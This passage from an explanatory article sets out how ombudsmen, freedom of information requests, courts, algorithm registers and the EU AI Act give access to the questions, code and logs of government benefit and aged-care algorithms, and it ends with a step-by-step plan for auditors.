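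But an inquiry into complaints can go further. In another investigation, the same office examined how agencies used automated processes to cancel job seekers' income support, and found cancellations under one section of the law unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman Finds Cancellation of Income Support Payments Under Target Compliance Framework*. The Ombudsman's report is titled *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*, after the fault it found. Lawyers can find such a fault by comparing a system with a statute, but to judge whether an algorithm gives a woman with dementia too little care, an ombudsman would also need clinicians and a sample of people to reassess.

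### Who can demand the questions, code and logs

An auditor can often find the assessment questions in published documents. Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing publishes its manual for assessors, the *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User guide* (2026). A spreadsheet that accompanies *Aged care functional assessment and care needs* (2026), from the government's health statistics institute, AIHW, sets out how four aged care programmes record what people can do and what they need. An outsider can start a schema review with these documents, but they do not establish how the software turns answers into a level.

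Freedom of information requests can bring out internal papers, such as the emails the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released about the aged care tool. The laws normally cover only information an agency already holds, so a department that has never counted how many people abandon a form at each question has no such figures to release. Agencies can also refuse requests, as Pennsylvania did when Escher and Banovic asked for its source code. Small groups may disappear from the figures agencies release, because statisticians round or suppress low counts to protect people's identities.

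A court can order an agency to hand over evidence, but only after somebody sues. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal disputes in 19 countries over algorithmic decisions on matters from jobs and credit to government benefits. Of the 120 that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they had obtained at least some evidence of how the system behaved, and in one of the 11 where they had none. Stewart, who coded the cases alone, warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the difference. For example, well-funded lawyers may choose stronger cases and also get more documents. Stewart proposes giving people the right to rerun their own decisions with changed facts before going to court. A refused claimant could then check, without seeing any code, whether the software had ignored her disability.

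Secrecy can also weaken a government's case in court. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful because it breached the right to private life (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026). The state had not disclosed the risk model, and the court held that the law behind the system was not transparent enough for anyone to verify it.

Ombudsmen can obtain an agency's records and question its staff, but in most countries they can only recommend a remedy. The agency may note the recommendation without accepting it, as Australia's health department did over aged care. Public audit offices usually have wider access to records, but they choose what to audit. The Australian National Audit Office lists the aged care assessment system as a possible audit.

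Some governments keep public registers of the algorithms they use. The Netherlands opened a national one in December 2022, and British government departments publish records in a standard format. If an entry gives a system's purpose and data sources but not its questions, defaults and cut-offs, an auditor can use it only to decide what to request next.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or reclaim those benefits. Suppliers will have to document these systems and design them to keep logs. Public authorities will have to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, will be able to demand the documentation.

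An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act also covers only software that infers its outputs from data or encoded knowledge, and its preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules written by people, as many benefit systems do. Robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26, would probably have fallen outside the Act.

### An order of work

An auditor with limited access can begin with the law and public documents and work towards somebody who has the power to see more:

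1. Compare the legal conditions with the form, the manual and any published data guide, and list the conditions that have no field.
2. Enter test households wherever the public can use the system without filing a claim.
3. Ask legal advisers, libraries and food banks for real cases that match the gaps, and put first the gaps that cost people the most.
4. Request counts for the codes concerned, including refusals, appeals, reversals and uses of "other". Using the agency's own field names makes the request harder to misunderstand.
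5. Compare those counts with a survey, or with a charity's list if its clients agree.
6. Take the worst gap to an ombudsman, audit office or lawyer, with the exact pattern of codes to search for.

An auditor with full access should copy the logs on the first day, because the agency may delete them on a schedule. The auditor should then review the schema and run test households through a copy of the real system, which together produce a list of suspected faults. After that, the auditor can follow real people from the first screen to the payment to see where each group drops out. Few outsiders have been able to do this. *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of a public employment agency that used five years of real decisions, notes that independent evaluations of public systems in use are still rare.

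Telephoning people is expensive, so it should start only when those results show which records to sample. The sample should include abandoned forms as well as refusals, and people whose award was too low as well as people who received none. Whenever a call confirms a fault, the auditor searches the whole database for the same pattern, and the agency can pay the people this finds without waiting for them to complain. The last step is a survey or a two-list estimate of how many entitled people are still missing from the database.
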